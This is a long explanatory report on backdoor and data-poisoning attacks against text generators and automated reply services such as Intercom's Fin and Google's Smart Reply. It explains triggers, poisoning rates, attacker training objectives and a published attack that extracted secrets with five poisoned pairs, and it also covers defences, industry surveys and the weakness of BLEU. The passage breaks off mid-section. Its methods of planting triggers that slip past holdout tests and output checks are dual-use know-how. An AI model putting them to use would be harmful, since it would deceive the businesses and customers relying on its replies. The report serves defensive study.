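# Backdoor attacks on automated reply systems and other text generation services

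## How automated reply services work and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input has a feature the attacker chose. Otherwise, the model works as its owner expects. This report covers backdoors in text generators, which output free text one token (a word or word piece) at a time, and particularly in those used by automated reply services. These services write or suggest answers to messages, and include email reply suggestions, customer service chatbots and bots that answer social media posts. A backdoored reply service might answer thousands of people correctly, then send an insult or an advertisement instead of an answer when a message contains a certain phrase or is about a certain topic.

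### The path of a message

Suppose a garden centre runs a chatbot. A customer writes that the hose she bought last week leaks and asks whether she can exchange it.

Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine* describes how Fin, a customer service agent that Intercom sells to other businesses, processes such a message. Software first checks the message for safety and relevance, filtering out requests for confidential information, for example. If the wording is unclear, the software rewords the message to make it a better search query. It also checks for conditions that the business has set in advance. A complaint, for instance, may start a fixed procedure instead of a freshly written answer. In the next step, called retrieval, the software searches help articles, past conversations and other approved material for relevant passages. The text generator receives these passages with the question and writes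 a draft. The software then checks the draft against the question and the retrieved material, and the customer sees the draft if it passes. If a problem arises at any stage, Fin tells the customer that it cannot answer, and a human takes over.

The garden centre also shapes the draft through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the software usually places before everything else the model reads. The garden centre might use it to keep replies brief, limit them to garden products and leave refunds to the staff. The US standards institute NIST (2025) stresses that this arrangement has a weakness, because instructions and data reach the model as one run of text, with no hard boundary between what the operator wrote and what came from the customer or a retrieved document.

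Some operators add a separate output filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one that runs both the prompt and the finished text through a set of classifiers, which are models that output one label from a fixed list. These classifiers are designed to detect specific categories of harmful content, not a polite reply that recommends the wrong product.

Services also differ in who sends the reply. A chatbot normally answers the customer directly, whereas an older-style email service suggests a few replies and sends nothing until a person taps one.

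### Ranking a fixed list and writing new text

Google's Smart Reply is the best-documented service of that older kind. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, reported that it assisted with 10% of the replies that people sent from the mobile version of Inbox, Google's email application at the time. A small neural network first estimated whether a message called for a short answer at all. A larger one then scored possible replies. If $o_1,\dots,o_n$ are the tokens of the incoming message and $r_1,\dots,r_m$ the tokens of a reply, the score is

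$$P(r_1,\dots,r_m \mid o_1,\dots,o_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(r_i \mid o_1,\dots,o_n,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the message and the reply tokens before it.

A model of this form can write a new reply one token at a time, or compute how probable an existing sentence is as a reply. Kannan and colleagues used their model only for the second task, although it could do both, because they wanted to control the quality of the replies. The model was trained on real mail, where the most probable answer is not always one that a company wants to show its users. Their examples include "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Banning single words would not have caught such replies, so they built a list of acceptable ones, starting from a few million of the most frequent anonymised sentences in the mail. The search then dropped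 any partial reply that did not match the beginning of a sentence on the list.

A later version of Smart Reply still chose its replies from a list. According to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), the software selected roughly the 100 best-scoring replies and usually showed three of them. If two were affirmative, the third had to be negative.

*Combing for Credentials* (Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compares services that choose replies from a fixed list with services that generate them. According to the paper, a fixed list is safer but less useful, while generated text takes more account of the message and can sound more natural. The difference matters for backdoors because a tampered model that can only choose from a vetted list can, at worst, choose badly. A text generator has no such list, so any limits on its output must come from its training,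 the system prompt or the filters around it. Fin, like other recent customer service agents, generates its answers.

### Where outside text and outside models come in

Developers usually train a text generator in two stages. In pretraining, it learns the general patterns of language from very large text collections, for instance by predicting missing words. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples of a specific task, which for a reply service are pairs of messages and responses.

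Few businesses do both rounds of training themselves, because adapting a model that someone else has pretrained is far cheaper. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recognized early on that this practice was a security problem, because many of the available models came from third parties whose identity nobody could verify, and users had no good tools for vetting them.

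The pretrained model is thus one outside ingredient. The pretraining text is another, since developers collect much of it from public sources. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may need 11 trillion tokens of text for the most efficient use of computing power, which is far more than people could check by hand. The third is the fine-tuning data, which often consists of messages from the service's users. Jayaraman and colleagues consider this a realistic route for an attacker, who can use the service and so add messages to its training data. Their experiments studied leaks of private training data, but an attacker could use the same route to plant a backdoor. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, names pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding (converting text into numerical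 vectors) as stages that an attacker can target.

According to Intercom's *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025), the company fine-tunes its own models on logs of conversations between Fin and the public, after removing names and other identifying details. All of its current models start from open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for others to download. Intercom excludes from the training data conversations with human agents and data from businesses that opt out, use a trial account or have their data hosted in Europe or Australia. In March 2026, Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reported that one of these in-house models had become the core answering model in nearly all English-language chat and email conversations. Fin was then resolving almost two million customer issues a week. A spokesperson confirmed to VentureBeat that the model had an open-weight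 base but declined to say which open-weight model it was based on. Intercom has since released a second version.

These accounts describe ordinary engineering and show no sign of tampering. One outside party supplies the starting model, and a very large number of strangers supply text. Removing names from the logs protects the customers' privacy but does not test whether a conversation was genuine.

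### Backdoor, trigger and the two conditions of success

The garden centre's developer fine-tunes the chatbot on 10,000 logged conversations, but a prankster has planted 50 of them. In each of the 50, a customer mentions a sundial and gets a sensible reply that ends with the remark that penguins are excellent swimmers. After training, the chatbot gives the woman with the leaking hose her exchange instructions and nothing more. When a man asks how long a sundial takes to arrive, it gives the correct delivery time, then adds that penguins are excellent swimmers.

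The mention of a sundial is the trigger, the feature of the input that sets off the backdoor. Here it is a single word, but it can also be a phrase or a topic. The message about the hose is a clean input, one without the trigger. The prankster uses data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. His poisoning rate, the share of training conversations he controls, is 0.5%. If the developer tries 100 messages about sundials and 90 of the replies mention penguins, the attack success rate is 90%.

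An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, supplying the finished model, or running the training for someone else. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) separates the first case from the other two, in which the attacker can also change the training procedure or the model's structure.

Either kind of attack must produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and leave the model's behaviour normal when it is absent. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) derived the second requirement from the position of a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model. The customer keeps some test examples back and accepts the model only if it reaches a certain accuracy on them, so a model whose backdoor pushed its accuracy below that level would be rejected. But the customer does not know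 the trigger, so the test examples almost certainly do not contain it, and a good score is no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

The need for normal behaviour also restricts the choice of trigger. Sheng and colleagues note that the trigger should be rare in everyday use so that ordinary messages don't set off the backdoor by accident. If the garden centre sells many sundials, customers asking about them will soon get replies about penguins, and someone will question those replies.

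In classic backdoor attacks, the attacker supplies the trigger, such as a mark on a road sign or a sentence in a review, and benefits when a classifier gets the input wrong. In text generation, as Zhang and colleagues observe, the input may come from an ordinary user whom the attacker does not control. The man who wanted a sundial, for example, did nothing unusual and did not know there was a backdoor to set off.

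### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and general poisoning

Three other attacks can produce similar text on the customer's screen, and the garden centre can serve for all of them.

Suppliers could hide a line in a product page telling any model that reads it to praise penguins. If the garden centre's chatbot retrieved the page while answering a question, its reply would then praise penguins. This is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in what a model reads while in use. (NIST's definition also includes instructions that the user types in directly.) Prompt injection doesn't change the model, so the chatbot would stop praising penguins once the garden centre removed the page. A backdoor is in the model's parameters, so anyone who copies the model also copies the backdoor. It needs only the trigger in the input, not an instruction.

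In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break its rules, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as role-play. The user is the attacker and usually the only person who sees the result. Jailbreaks and backdoors can overlap, because an attacker can plant a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. NIST describes the trigger for such a backdoor as a universal jailbreak. The attacker still has to plant that backdoor during training, whereas an ordinary jailbreak requires no access to training.

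Poisoning can also make a model worse overall. If the prankster filled the logs with gibberish, every customer would get poorer answers, including the one with the hose. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that operators can usually detect it from their standard performance measures. Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day in 2016, is closer to availability poisoning than to a backdoor. Sheng and colleagues use "data poisoning attack" only for attempts to degrade a model in general, as opposed to planting a backdoor, while NIST applies "data poisoning" to any attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data, including those that plant a backdoor. The wider usage is more practical because the method is the same and only the aim differs.

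### From road signs to text

Backdoor research began with images. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US traffic signs that misclassified stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limit signs, while its accuracy on unmarked images dropped by less than 1%. After they retrained the model on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. NIST credits this work as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

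Later work put backdoors into text classifiers. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained a model on 10,000 film reviews to tell favourable ones from unfavourable ones. When they poisoned 1% of the training examples, or about 100 reviews, the model labelled some 95% of the unfavourable reviews that contained the trigger as favourable. Its accuracy on clean reviews stayed within two percentage points of an untouched model's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already put a backdoor into a model that predicts the next word a person will type, which is a small step towards generated text.

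In 2020, Zhang and colleagues put a backdoor in GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. Their altered version continued ordinary passages much as the original did, but produced abusive text when the trigger was present. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, found that most published attacks on language models still targeted classification, and that reports of backdoors in text generation became common only with large language models. They suspect this is because a link between a trigger and a single label is easier for a model to learn.

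## Threat analyses and surveys: why reply services are a plausible target

Most published attacks on language models target classifiers, but automated reply services have five features that could attract a backdoor attacker. Some learn from users' messages, and some send replies that no employee has read. One model may answer for many businesses. Recipients have reason to trust a reply that carries a familiar name, and anyone can send the service a message. Intercom's Fin has all five. (Intercom renamed itself Fin in 2026, according to its company history.) These features suggest that an attack could work and would be worth the trouble, but they are not evidence that one has happened.

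### Training on users' messages

According to Fin's page about its models, Apex, its answering model, was trained on millions of support interactions. The second version, Apex 2.0, combines a stronger base model with new training data, so an attacker who missed the first version had another chance with the second. The company leaves some businesses' conversations out of training, including those of businesses that have signed the contract US law requires for handling patients' records, but a stranger using the chat window can't tell whether a business is excluded.

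Fin may be unusual in learning this way. Eoghan McCabe, Intercom's chief executive, told VentureBeat in March 2026 that his company was the first in its field to train its own model and that no competitor would have one for at least a year. If he is right, most competing agents run on general models from the large AI laboratories, and a complaint sent to one of them does not directly train a model that answers other customers. Jayaraman and colleagues describe email suggestion services as typically fine-tuning on their own users' messages, but their account dates from 2022.

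Email is also easier to poison than a customer service chat. Someone with two email accounts can write both the message and the reply, but a customer who writes to Fin writes only one side of the conversation. The prankster at the garden centre would first have to get Fin to make the remark about penguins, and Fin's automatic checks might block it.

Research on user feedback suggests that this obstacle is not decisive. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied models that developers adjust according to users' upvotes and downvotes. A single user, using only prompts and votes, could change such a model's outputs for everyone else. The changes included invented facts, false financial news and a tendency to write insecure computer code. Intercom also uses a training signal that depends on customers. VentureBeat reported that the company trained Apex with reinforcement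 learning, rewarding the model when real issues were resolved. An attacker might try to influence that signal by pretending to be satisfied, though Hillel and colleagues tested votes, not resolutions.

He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that researchers too readily assume attackers can reach the training data. Large developers rarely disclose their datasets, and they also clean them. Meta, for example, filters unsafe and low-quality documents out of the web text it uses to pretrain its open-weight Llama models. Developers produce or supervise much of the data used in later training, and a business that fine-tunes a model usually has a dataset small enough to check.

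This objection is strong against attacks on a general-purpose model's later training, but weaker against attacks on a service that learns from its own logs, because strangers write half of every conversation and no team could read millions of them. A filter for unsafe or low-quality text would also have little reason to reject a polite question about a sundial followed by a helpful answer that ends with one odd remark. Outsiders can write supervised data too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, and an attacker could join a contractor's staff.

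*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined text that third parties inject into web pages and concluded that it can get into pretraining data at a practical scale. Models for languages with little text online may be especially exposed, since the same amount of poison makes up a larger share of their training data. Attackers can also study the data sources and filtering tools that developers publish, although the paper leaves open how much this would help them.

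An attacker still can't be sure what a company will train on, or whether the effect will last. He and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that later training can dilute or overwrite poison from an earlier stage, particularly when developers adjust the model to human preferences. But an attacker doesn't need certainty if each attempt takes little effort. A failed conversation takes a few minutes, and after every new release the attacker can send the trigger and check whether the reply has changed. Fine-tuning on service logs also comes late, so fewer stages remain that could weaken the poison. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the training set.

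### Replies that no employee reads

According to VentureBeat, Fin resolved an average of 67% of its customers' issues without human help in March 2026, up from 23% at launch. Some large businesses reached 75%. Employees therefore mainly see the conversations that Fin could not finish. If a backdoored reply recommends an inferior hose and the customer thanks Fin and buys it, the conversation counts as a success.

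Fin automatically checks each draft against the retrieved material. This check might catch the penguins, since no help article about sundials mentions them. It is less likely to catch a reply that favours one of two hoses when the articles describe both.

*2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), a survey report by the consulting firm PwC, makes the stricter recommendation that where the outcome has to be correct every time, an AI agent's output should first pass through a control that the agent cannot influence, such as a review or an approval step. Having a human read every reply would meet that standard but would remove most of the savings that businesses buy Fin for.

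Google's original Smart Reply was much safer in this respect because it drew its suggestions from a vetted list and a person had to tap one to use it. At worst, a hurried user would send an unsuitable reply. Services designed this way are therefore not much of a worry, but this reasoning does not apply to Fin.

The customer has little reason to be suspicious, because the answer to her question appears in the garden centre's own chat window. The published evidence on this point comes more from worried businesses than from customers. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, quote a financial technology company that was "Worried about inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". Its system suggested financial products to users. Since then, product advice has become a normal part of automated replies. Fin's maker now sells versions for sales teams and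 online shops, where a planted recommendation would look much like the others.

### One model for many businesses

When Apex 1.0 came out, Intercom's existing customers got it automatically and at no extra cost. Until then, Fin's core answering model had come from outside laboratories, initially as versions of GPT and later as Claude Sonnet 4.0. Intercom reported that the change raised the share of issues resolved at one large gaming company from 68% to 75% overnight. The example shows how quickly a supplier's decision can change the replies that a business sends. A backdoor in the model would have reached every customer using it in the same way.

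The model, Apex, can also be used outside Fin. In March 2026, VentureBeat reported that businesses could not license it separately or build it into their own products. *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (The Letter Two, 2026) reports that by early April, Intercom was offering outside developers direct access to it.

An attacker could also target the material used to build such a model. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) identifies public datasets and downloadable pretrained models as two common entry points, because practitioners often combine one of each to build their own model. Intercom won't name the open-weight model on which Apex is based, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it intends to change base models over time. This makes an attack less likely to succeed if it relies on tampering with one open-weight model and hoping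 that Intercom will choose it. It also means that the garden centre cannot find out whether researchers have discovered a problem in the model behind its chatbot.

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, ten of which used machine learning as a ready-made service. The researchers found that organisations tended to leave security to the provider, so many buyers would not think to ask about it.

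### Open access and the cheaper alternative

Anyone can write to a public chat window, so an attacker can contribute text and test whether a backdoor works without stealing a password.

A good objection to the whole scenario is that the same openness often makes prompt injection easier than a backdoor. A supplier who hides an instruction in a product page doesn't have to get anything into the training data, wait for a new model or worry about what later training will do. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists the poisoning of both retrieved documents and training data, and a reply service that searches help articles is exposed to both.

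Prompt injection is probably the better choice for an attacker who wants to influence one business for a week. A backdoor makes more sense for someone who wants to reach every business that uses a model and have the effect last after any single page is deleted. It also leaves no instruction in the input for a filter to find. Presumably fewer attackers have such plans, and they would need more patience.

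### Drawing other people's data out of a reply service

The closest published analysis of an attack on a reply product is the Smart Reply study by Jayaraman and colleagues at the University of Virginia and Microsoft. Their attacker used a backdoor to steal private data. After training, a certain kind of message made the model list secrets from other people's messages instead of suggesting an ordinary reply.

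The researchers built their own version of a reply service by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 100,000 pairs of messages and responses from Reddit. Since they could not use real secrets, they created 100 simulated email addresses, 100 passwords and 100 credentials, each combining an address with a password. They inserted each secret into ten different responses. The attacker contributed five pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.005%.

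Earlier attacks of this sort usually assumed that the attacker could query the model directly. Here, the attacker could only send messages through the service's front end, which altered them slightly before passing them to the model, and read the three replies the service suggested. The table gives the average number of secrets, out of 100 of each kind, that the attacker recovered with 20 queries.

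| Kind of secret | Ordinary training | Early stopping | Differential privacy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email addresses | 21.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Passwords | 37.0 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| Credentials | 17.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Without the five poisoned pairs, the same number of queries recovered no credentials. When each secret occurred five times in the training data instead of ten, the attack still recovered a significant number with poisoning, but nothing meaningful without it. The front end offered some protection, since a single query through it recovered 6 email addresses, compared with 18 with direct access to the model's probabilities.

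The first defence the researchers tried was early stopping, a common way to keep a model from memorising its training data. The training software goes through the examples many times. At first, the model gets better at predicting both these examples and ones it has not seen, but after a while it improves only on the training examples. Early stopping ends the training at about that point, which for GPT-2 came after two passes instead of ten. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would have to guess among, so lower is better. On unseen pairs, it was 43.4 after two passes and 48.3 after ten.

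Stopping early therefore gave a better model that also leaked less. It worked well for email addresses and credentials, but the model still leaked about 60% as many passwords as before. Jayaraman and colleagues suspect that common passwords are easier to extract because they are simple.

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one example, $M$ the training procedure, and $S$ any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if

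$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every such choice of $D$, $D'$ and $S$. A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing an example can barely change the probability of any result, while $\delta$ allows for a small departure from this limit. In practice, the training software caps the influence of each example on each adjustment of the parameters and adds random noise.

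The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 1 and $\delta$ to 0.000005. One example could then change the probability of a result by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7, apart from the tiny allowance for $\delta$. Neither form of the attack recovered anything, except for a single password in two cases, which might have been chance. But this limit applies to a single example, and each secret occurred in ten. For a group of ten, the factor grows to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is hardly a limit, so the zeros in the table are an experimental result that the mathematics did not guarantee.

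The protection also raised perplexity on unseen pairs to 59.1, though Jayaraman and colleagues report that the replies still read naturally. They then tested a much weaker setting, with $\varepsilon$ at 100, 100 poisoned pairs and each password in 1,000 places. In this setting, 20 queries recovered up to 27 passwords, but still no credentials.

It is hard to say how much of this would happen in a real product. The secrets were simulated, and when each appeared only once, the attack through the front end recovered none. People do repeat their email addresses in many messages, but they are less likely to repeat a password ten times. The researchers also made sure that their secrets and poisoned pairs would survive the scrubber, the software that removes personal data before training, so a real attacker would lose some of both. GPT-2 is also very old, and Intercom told VentureBeat that Apex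 had hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many. The numbers in the table are therefore not estimates of leak rates for current services. The finding more likely to last is that an ordinary user could carry out the attack with five training examples and the normal message box.

### What organisations fear and prepare for

Businesses worried about poisoning before text generators were common. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft asked 28 organisations which attack on their machine-learning systems would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and four chose backdoored models. The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could name only one attack. The researchers thought Tay's fame might explain the concern about poisoning.

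The organisations were worried but had done little to prepare. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems, and only six of the full sample of 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who dealt with malicious email every day, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". The sample included no startups and many organisations in security-sensitive fields such as health care and banking, so it is useful for understanding early attitudes but not for estimating how common they were across industry.

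*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and even smaller academic study, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. With only 12 people, a few different answers could have changed these results. If the pattern is real, though, the level of concern a survey finds depends a good deal on its respondents' backgrounds.

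Commercial surveys are far larger. The most alarming figure comes from IO, a compliance software company also known as ISMS.online. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reported IO's finding that 26% of organisations had suffered a data poisoning attack, a threat people had previously thought more theoretical than widespread. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) gives the sample as 3,001 security managers in the UK and US, which implies that about 780 answered yes.

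It is unclear what those 780 people had seen. IO's press release uses "data poisoning" for planting hidden backdoors, sabotaging a model's performance and manipulating its results. A manager who had found corrupted records could have said yes without knowing whether anyone had tampered with them on purpose. A manager whose model has a well-made backdoor, on the other hand, will have noticed nothing and will wrongly answer no. We cannot tell from the survey how large either error is. In the same survey, 86% of respondents said they felt prepared for data poisoning.

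PwC's survey ran from May to July 2026 and drew answers from 3,934 executives, in business and technology roles, across 71 countries. Its report is the best recent survey because it has a large, international sample and asks about readiness, which managers are better placed to judge. Half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems among their biggest gaps in preparedness, ahead of threats to cloud services (40%) and ransomware (33%). Asked separately about particular attacks, 52% of security and risk leaders named data poisoning among those they were least prepared for.

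IO and PwC asked different questions, so this result does not necessarily contradict IO's 86%. Markovic (2026) explains in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* that PwC's percentages are the share of respondents who put each threat in their top five. Even a leader with excellent defences has to name some threats. If a list had ten entries, random choices would put each one in the top five half the time. PwC's figures are therefore better for comparing threats than for judging how exposed companies are. In that comparison, data poisoning ties with attacks that alter a model's input and is one percentage point behind autonomous botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

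PwC did not ask about reply services or separate backdoors from other kinds of poisoning, so its respondents could have been thinking of a fraud detector or a medical classifier. Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, a survey by a security company, has a similar limitation, but it does show which other AI risks concern respondents. In that survey, 61% were concerned about AI exposing sensitive data, and 34% about the integrity of models, including poisoning. The two concerns overlap, since the Smart Reply attack used poisoning to expose sensitive data.

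The measures companies have taken are easier to check than their fears. PwC found that the average company had put only three of seven data protection measures in place throughout the organisation, and that 5% had all seven. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found that 71% of organisations had never rehearsed their response to an AI incident (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*).

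## How a backdoor in a text generator differs from one in a classifier

A backdoor works differently in a fraud detector than in a chatbot, although surveys such as PwC's do not separate the two. A fraud detector is a classifier, so researchers can measure a backdoor by counting wrong labels. A chatbot produces text, so the attacker has far more harmful outputs to choose from and researchers have no simple way to count successful attacks.

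### One label or many tokens

A text classifier, such as a spam filter for the garden centre's email, computes a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one (Si, Backes and colleagues, *Two-in-One*, 2023). A text generator computes a probability for every possible token at each position in the reply, and the software picks one token after another.

To get an advertisement past the spam filter, an attacker only has to make "not spam" more probable than "spam" when the trigger is present, so a probability of 51% works as well as 99%. Making a text generator produce a planted sentence is harder because the probabilities of the sentence's tokens multiply. If the remark about penguins has ten tokens and the backdoored model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the whole remark has probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. With 20 tokens, it would be about 12%.

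The attacker's position is usually better than this. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so most of the difficulty is at the start. Once a reply contains "penguins are excellent", any decent model of English will make "swimmers" fairly likely. The attacker also rarely needs one exact wording. If $H$ is the set of all replies that would serve the attacker's purpose, and $x'$ is a message with the trigger, the probability of success is

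$$P(H\mid x')=\sum_{y\in H}p(y\mid x')$$

$H$ contains a single label for the spam filter, but an enormous number of texts for an attacker who wants the chatbot to insult people. Each of these texts may be very improbable even when their probabilities add up to nearly 1.

Many text generation services choose tokens partly at random to vary their replies. The same message can therefore activate a backdoor one time and get a normal reply the next, whereas a classifier normally gives the same label to the same input. This makes a single normal reply to a message containing the trigger weak evidence that a text generator has no backdoor.

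### The attacker's training objective

In both cases, the attacker's goal is a model that performs two tasks at once. For a classifier, Sheng and colleagues write it as finding the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$E_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big]+E_{(x^*,t)\in D_{\text{poison}}}\big[L(f(x^*;\theta),t)\big]$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, and the loss $L$ measures how far that output is from the one in the training data. The first term is the average loss on clean examples, which have the correct label $y$. The second is the average loss on poisoned examples, which have the attacker's label $t$.

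Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a corresponding definition for text generators in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* and tested it on machine translation and dialogue. A June 2021 preprint of the study has the same title but a different first author (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2021). It uses the same definition but reports partly different experiments.

In their definition, a clean pair $(x,y)$ consists of an input and a normal output, and an attacked pair $(x',y')$ consists of an input with the trigger and a malicious output. The attacker wants the parameters

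$$\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta}\Big[\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\log p(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{(x',y')\in D_{\text{attack}}}\log p(y'\mid x')\Big]$$

Training should make the normal outputs probable for clean inputs and the malicious outputs probable for triggered ones. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so training can work on each token separately. It also makes very improbable tokens count heavily. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.7 and that of 0.01 is about −4.6, so even one very improbable token in the malicious reply makes the sum much lower.

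The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between clean and attacked data. At 1, the formula describes ordinary training on clean data, and at 0 the model would learn only malicious replies. An attacker who supplies a finished model can choose $\lambda$, whereas the prankster who plants conversations in the garden centre's logs can only change the balance through the number he plants. When $\lambda$ is one half, the formula is equivalent to ordinary training on both sets together, and if there are 100 clean pairs for every attacked one, the clean pairs dominate the total.

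The two definitions differ mainly in the attacker's output. Every poisoned example for the classifier has the same label $t$, but the generator's target text $y'$ can vary between attacked pairs. When it does, the generator has to learn a kind of reply rather than a single answer, which may help explain why chatbots were harder to backdoor than classifiers in later experiments.

### Wrong labels and harmful words

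A text generator can go wrong in many ways, whereas a spam filter with two labels can be wrong about a message in only one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant the sentiment of its answers or write code that an intruder can exploit. An attacker could plant any of these in the same model, and a test designed for one would probably miss the others.

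A backdoor in a classifier also causes harm less directly than one in a text generator, because a wrong label does nothing until a person or a program acts on it. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a detection system that classifies toxic comments as benign. Readers suffer only when the website publishes the comment, so the website can still protect them before then, for instance by having a moderator look at comments from new accounts. An insult from a chatbot does its harm as soon as the customer reads it. If the service sends replies directly, only its own automatic checks can stop the insult from reaching the customer.

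The distinction is less clear for advice. If a backdoored chatbot recommends an inferior hose, the customer loses nothing until she buys it, and planted code is harmless until someone runs it. In these cases a text generator, like a classifier, does harm through a later decision, but the person deciding has just read an explanation of why it is a good idea, which a classifier's label does not provide.

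A reply service can have both kinds of backdoor, because its output filter is usually a classifier. An attacker who put a backdoor in the filter could let through abusive replies that the text generator produced for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

A moderator can fairly easily confirm that a classifier mislabelled a toxic comment by reading it. It is harder to show that a chatbot's recommendation was planted, because a chatbot without a backdoor might have recommended the same product, and there is no single correct reply to compare it with.

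### Counting successes with BLEU

For classifiers, the attack success rate has a precise definition. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) inserts the trigger into test examples whose true label differs from the attacker's and calculates the fraction that the model then gives the attacker's label. Examples that already had that label are excluded because they would count as successes even without a backdoor. Two researchers with the same model, trigger and test examples will get the same number.

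Sun and colleagues needed something similar for text and used BLEU, a score that researchers developed for machine translation. BLEU measures how many words and short runs of words an output shares with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the formula as

$$\text{BLEU-}N=b\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\beta_n\log P_n\Big)$$

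$P_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference. The weights $\beta_n$ are usually equal, and $b$ lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. The usual version, BLEU-4, uses runs of up to four words. Researchers often multiply the result by 100, so a perfect match scores 100.

Suppose a customer asks when her sundial will come, and the reference reply is "It should arrive within three working days." A chatbot that answers "You will have it by Friday" shares almost nothing with the reference and scores about 0, although the answer may be just as good. If it answers "It should not arrive within three working days", it shares eight of nine single tokens (counting the full stop), six of eight pairs, four of seven runs of three and three of six runs of four. Its score is

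$$100\times\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}\right)^{1/4}\approx 66$$

This is very high for a reply that means the opposite.

Scoring a text by the words it shares with a reference works better for translation than for conversation. Acceptable translations of a sentence have the same meaning and tend to share words, but acceptable replies to a message often differ in both. Liu and colleagues describe an exchange in which one speaker suggests seeing a film. The model scores 0 because its reply accepts enthusiastically, in different words from the reference reply, which turns the idea down.

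They also asked people to rate replies and compared the ratings with BLEU using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the replies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between BLEU-4 and human ratings was 0.34 for Twitter conversations. For technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, which are closer to customer service, it was 0.12, too low to distinguish from chance. When the researchers randomly split the human judges into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so the judges agreed on which replies were good. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) later found a correlation of −0.883 between BLEU-4 and human ratings of dialogue systems, so systems with higher BLEU scores tended to get worse ratings in that test.

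### Why 90.19 and 0.27 are not comparable

Fan and colleagues built attacked versions of two standard translation datasets and one film dialogue dataset. The smaller translation dataset, IWSLT, has 153,000 pairs of English and German sentences. The dialogue dataset, OpenSubtitles, has 41 million pairs of lines.

The main experiment used an inserted word as the trigger. In translation, the same malicious sentence of three words and a full stop replaced the correct output of every attacked pair. For dialogue, the researchers wanted the offensive replies to be varied and to fit the conversation. They searched the subtitles for lines with at least one reply that contained a word from a hate-speech dictionary and at least one that did not. The first kind served as malicious replies and the second as clean ones. The training set contained 134,436 different malicious replies.

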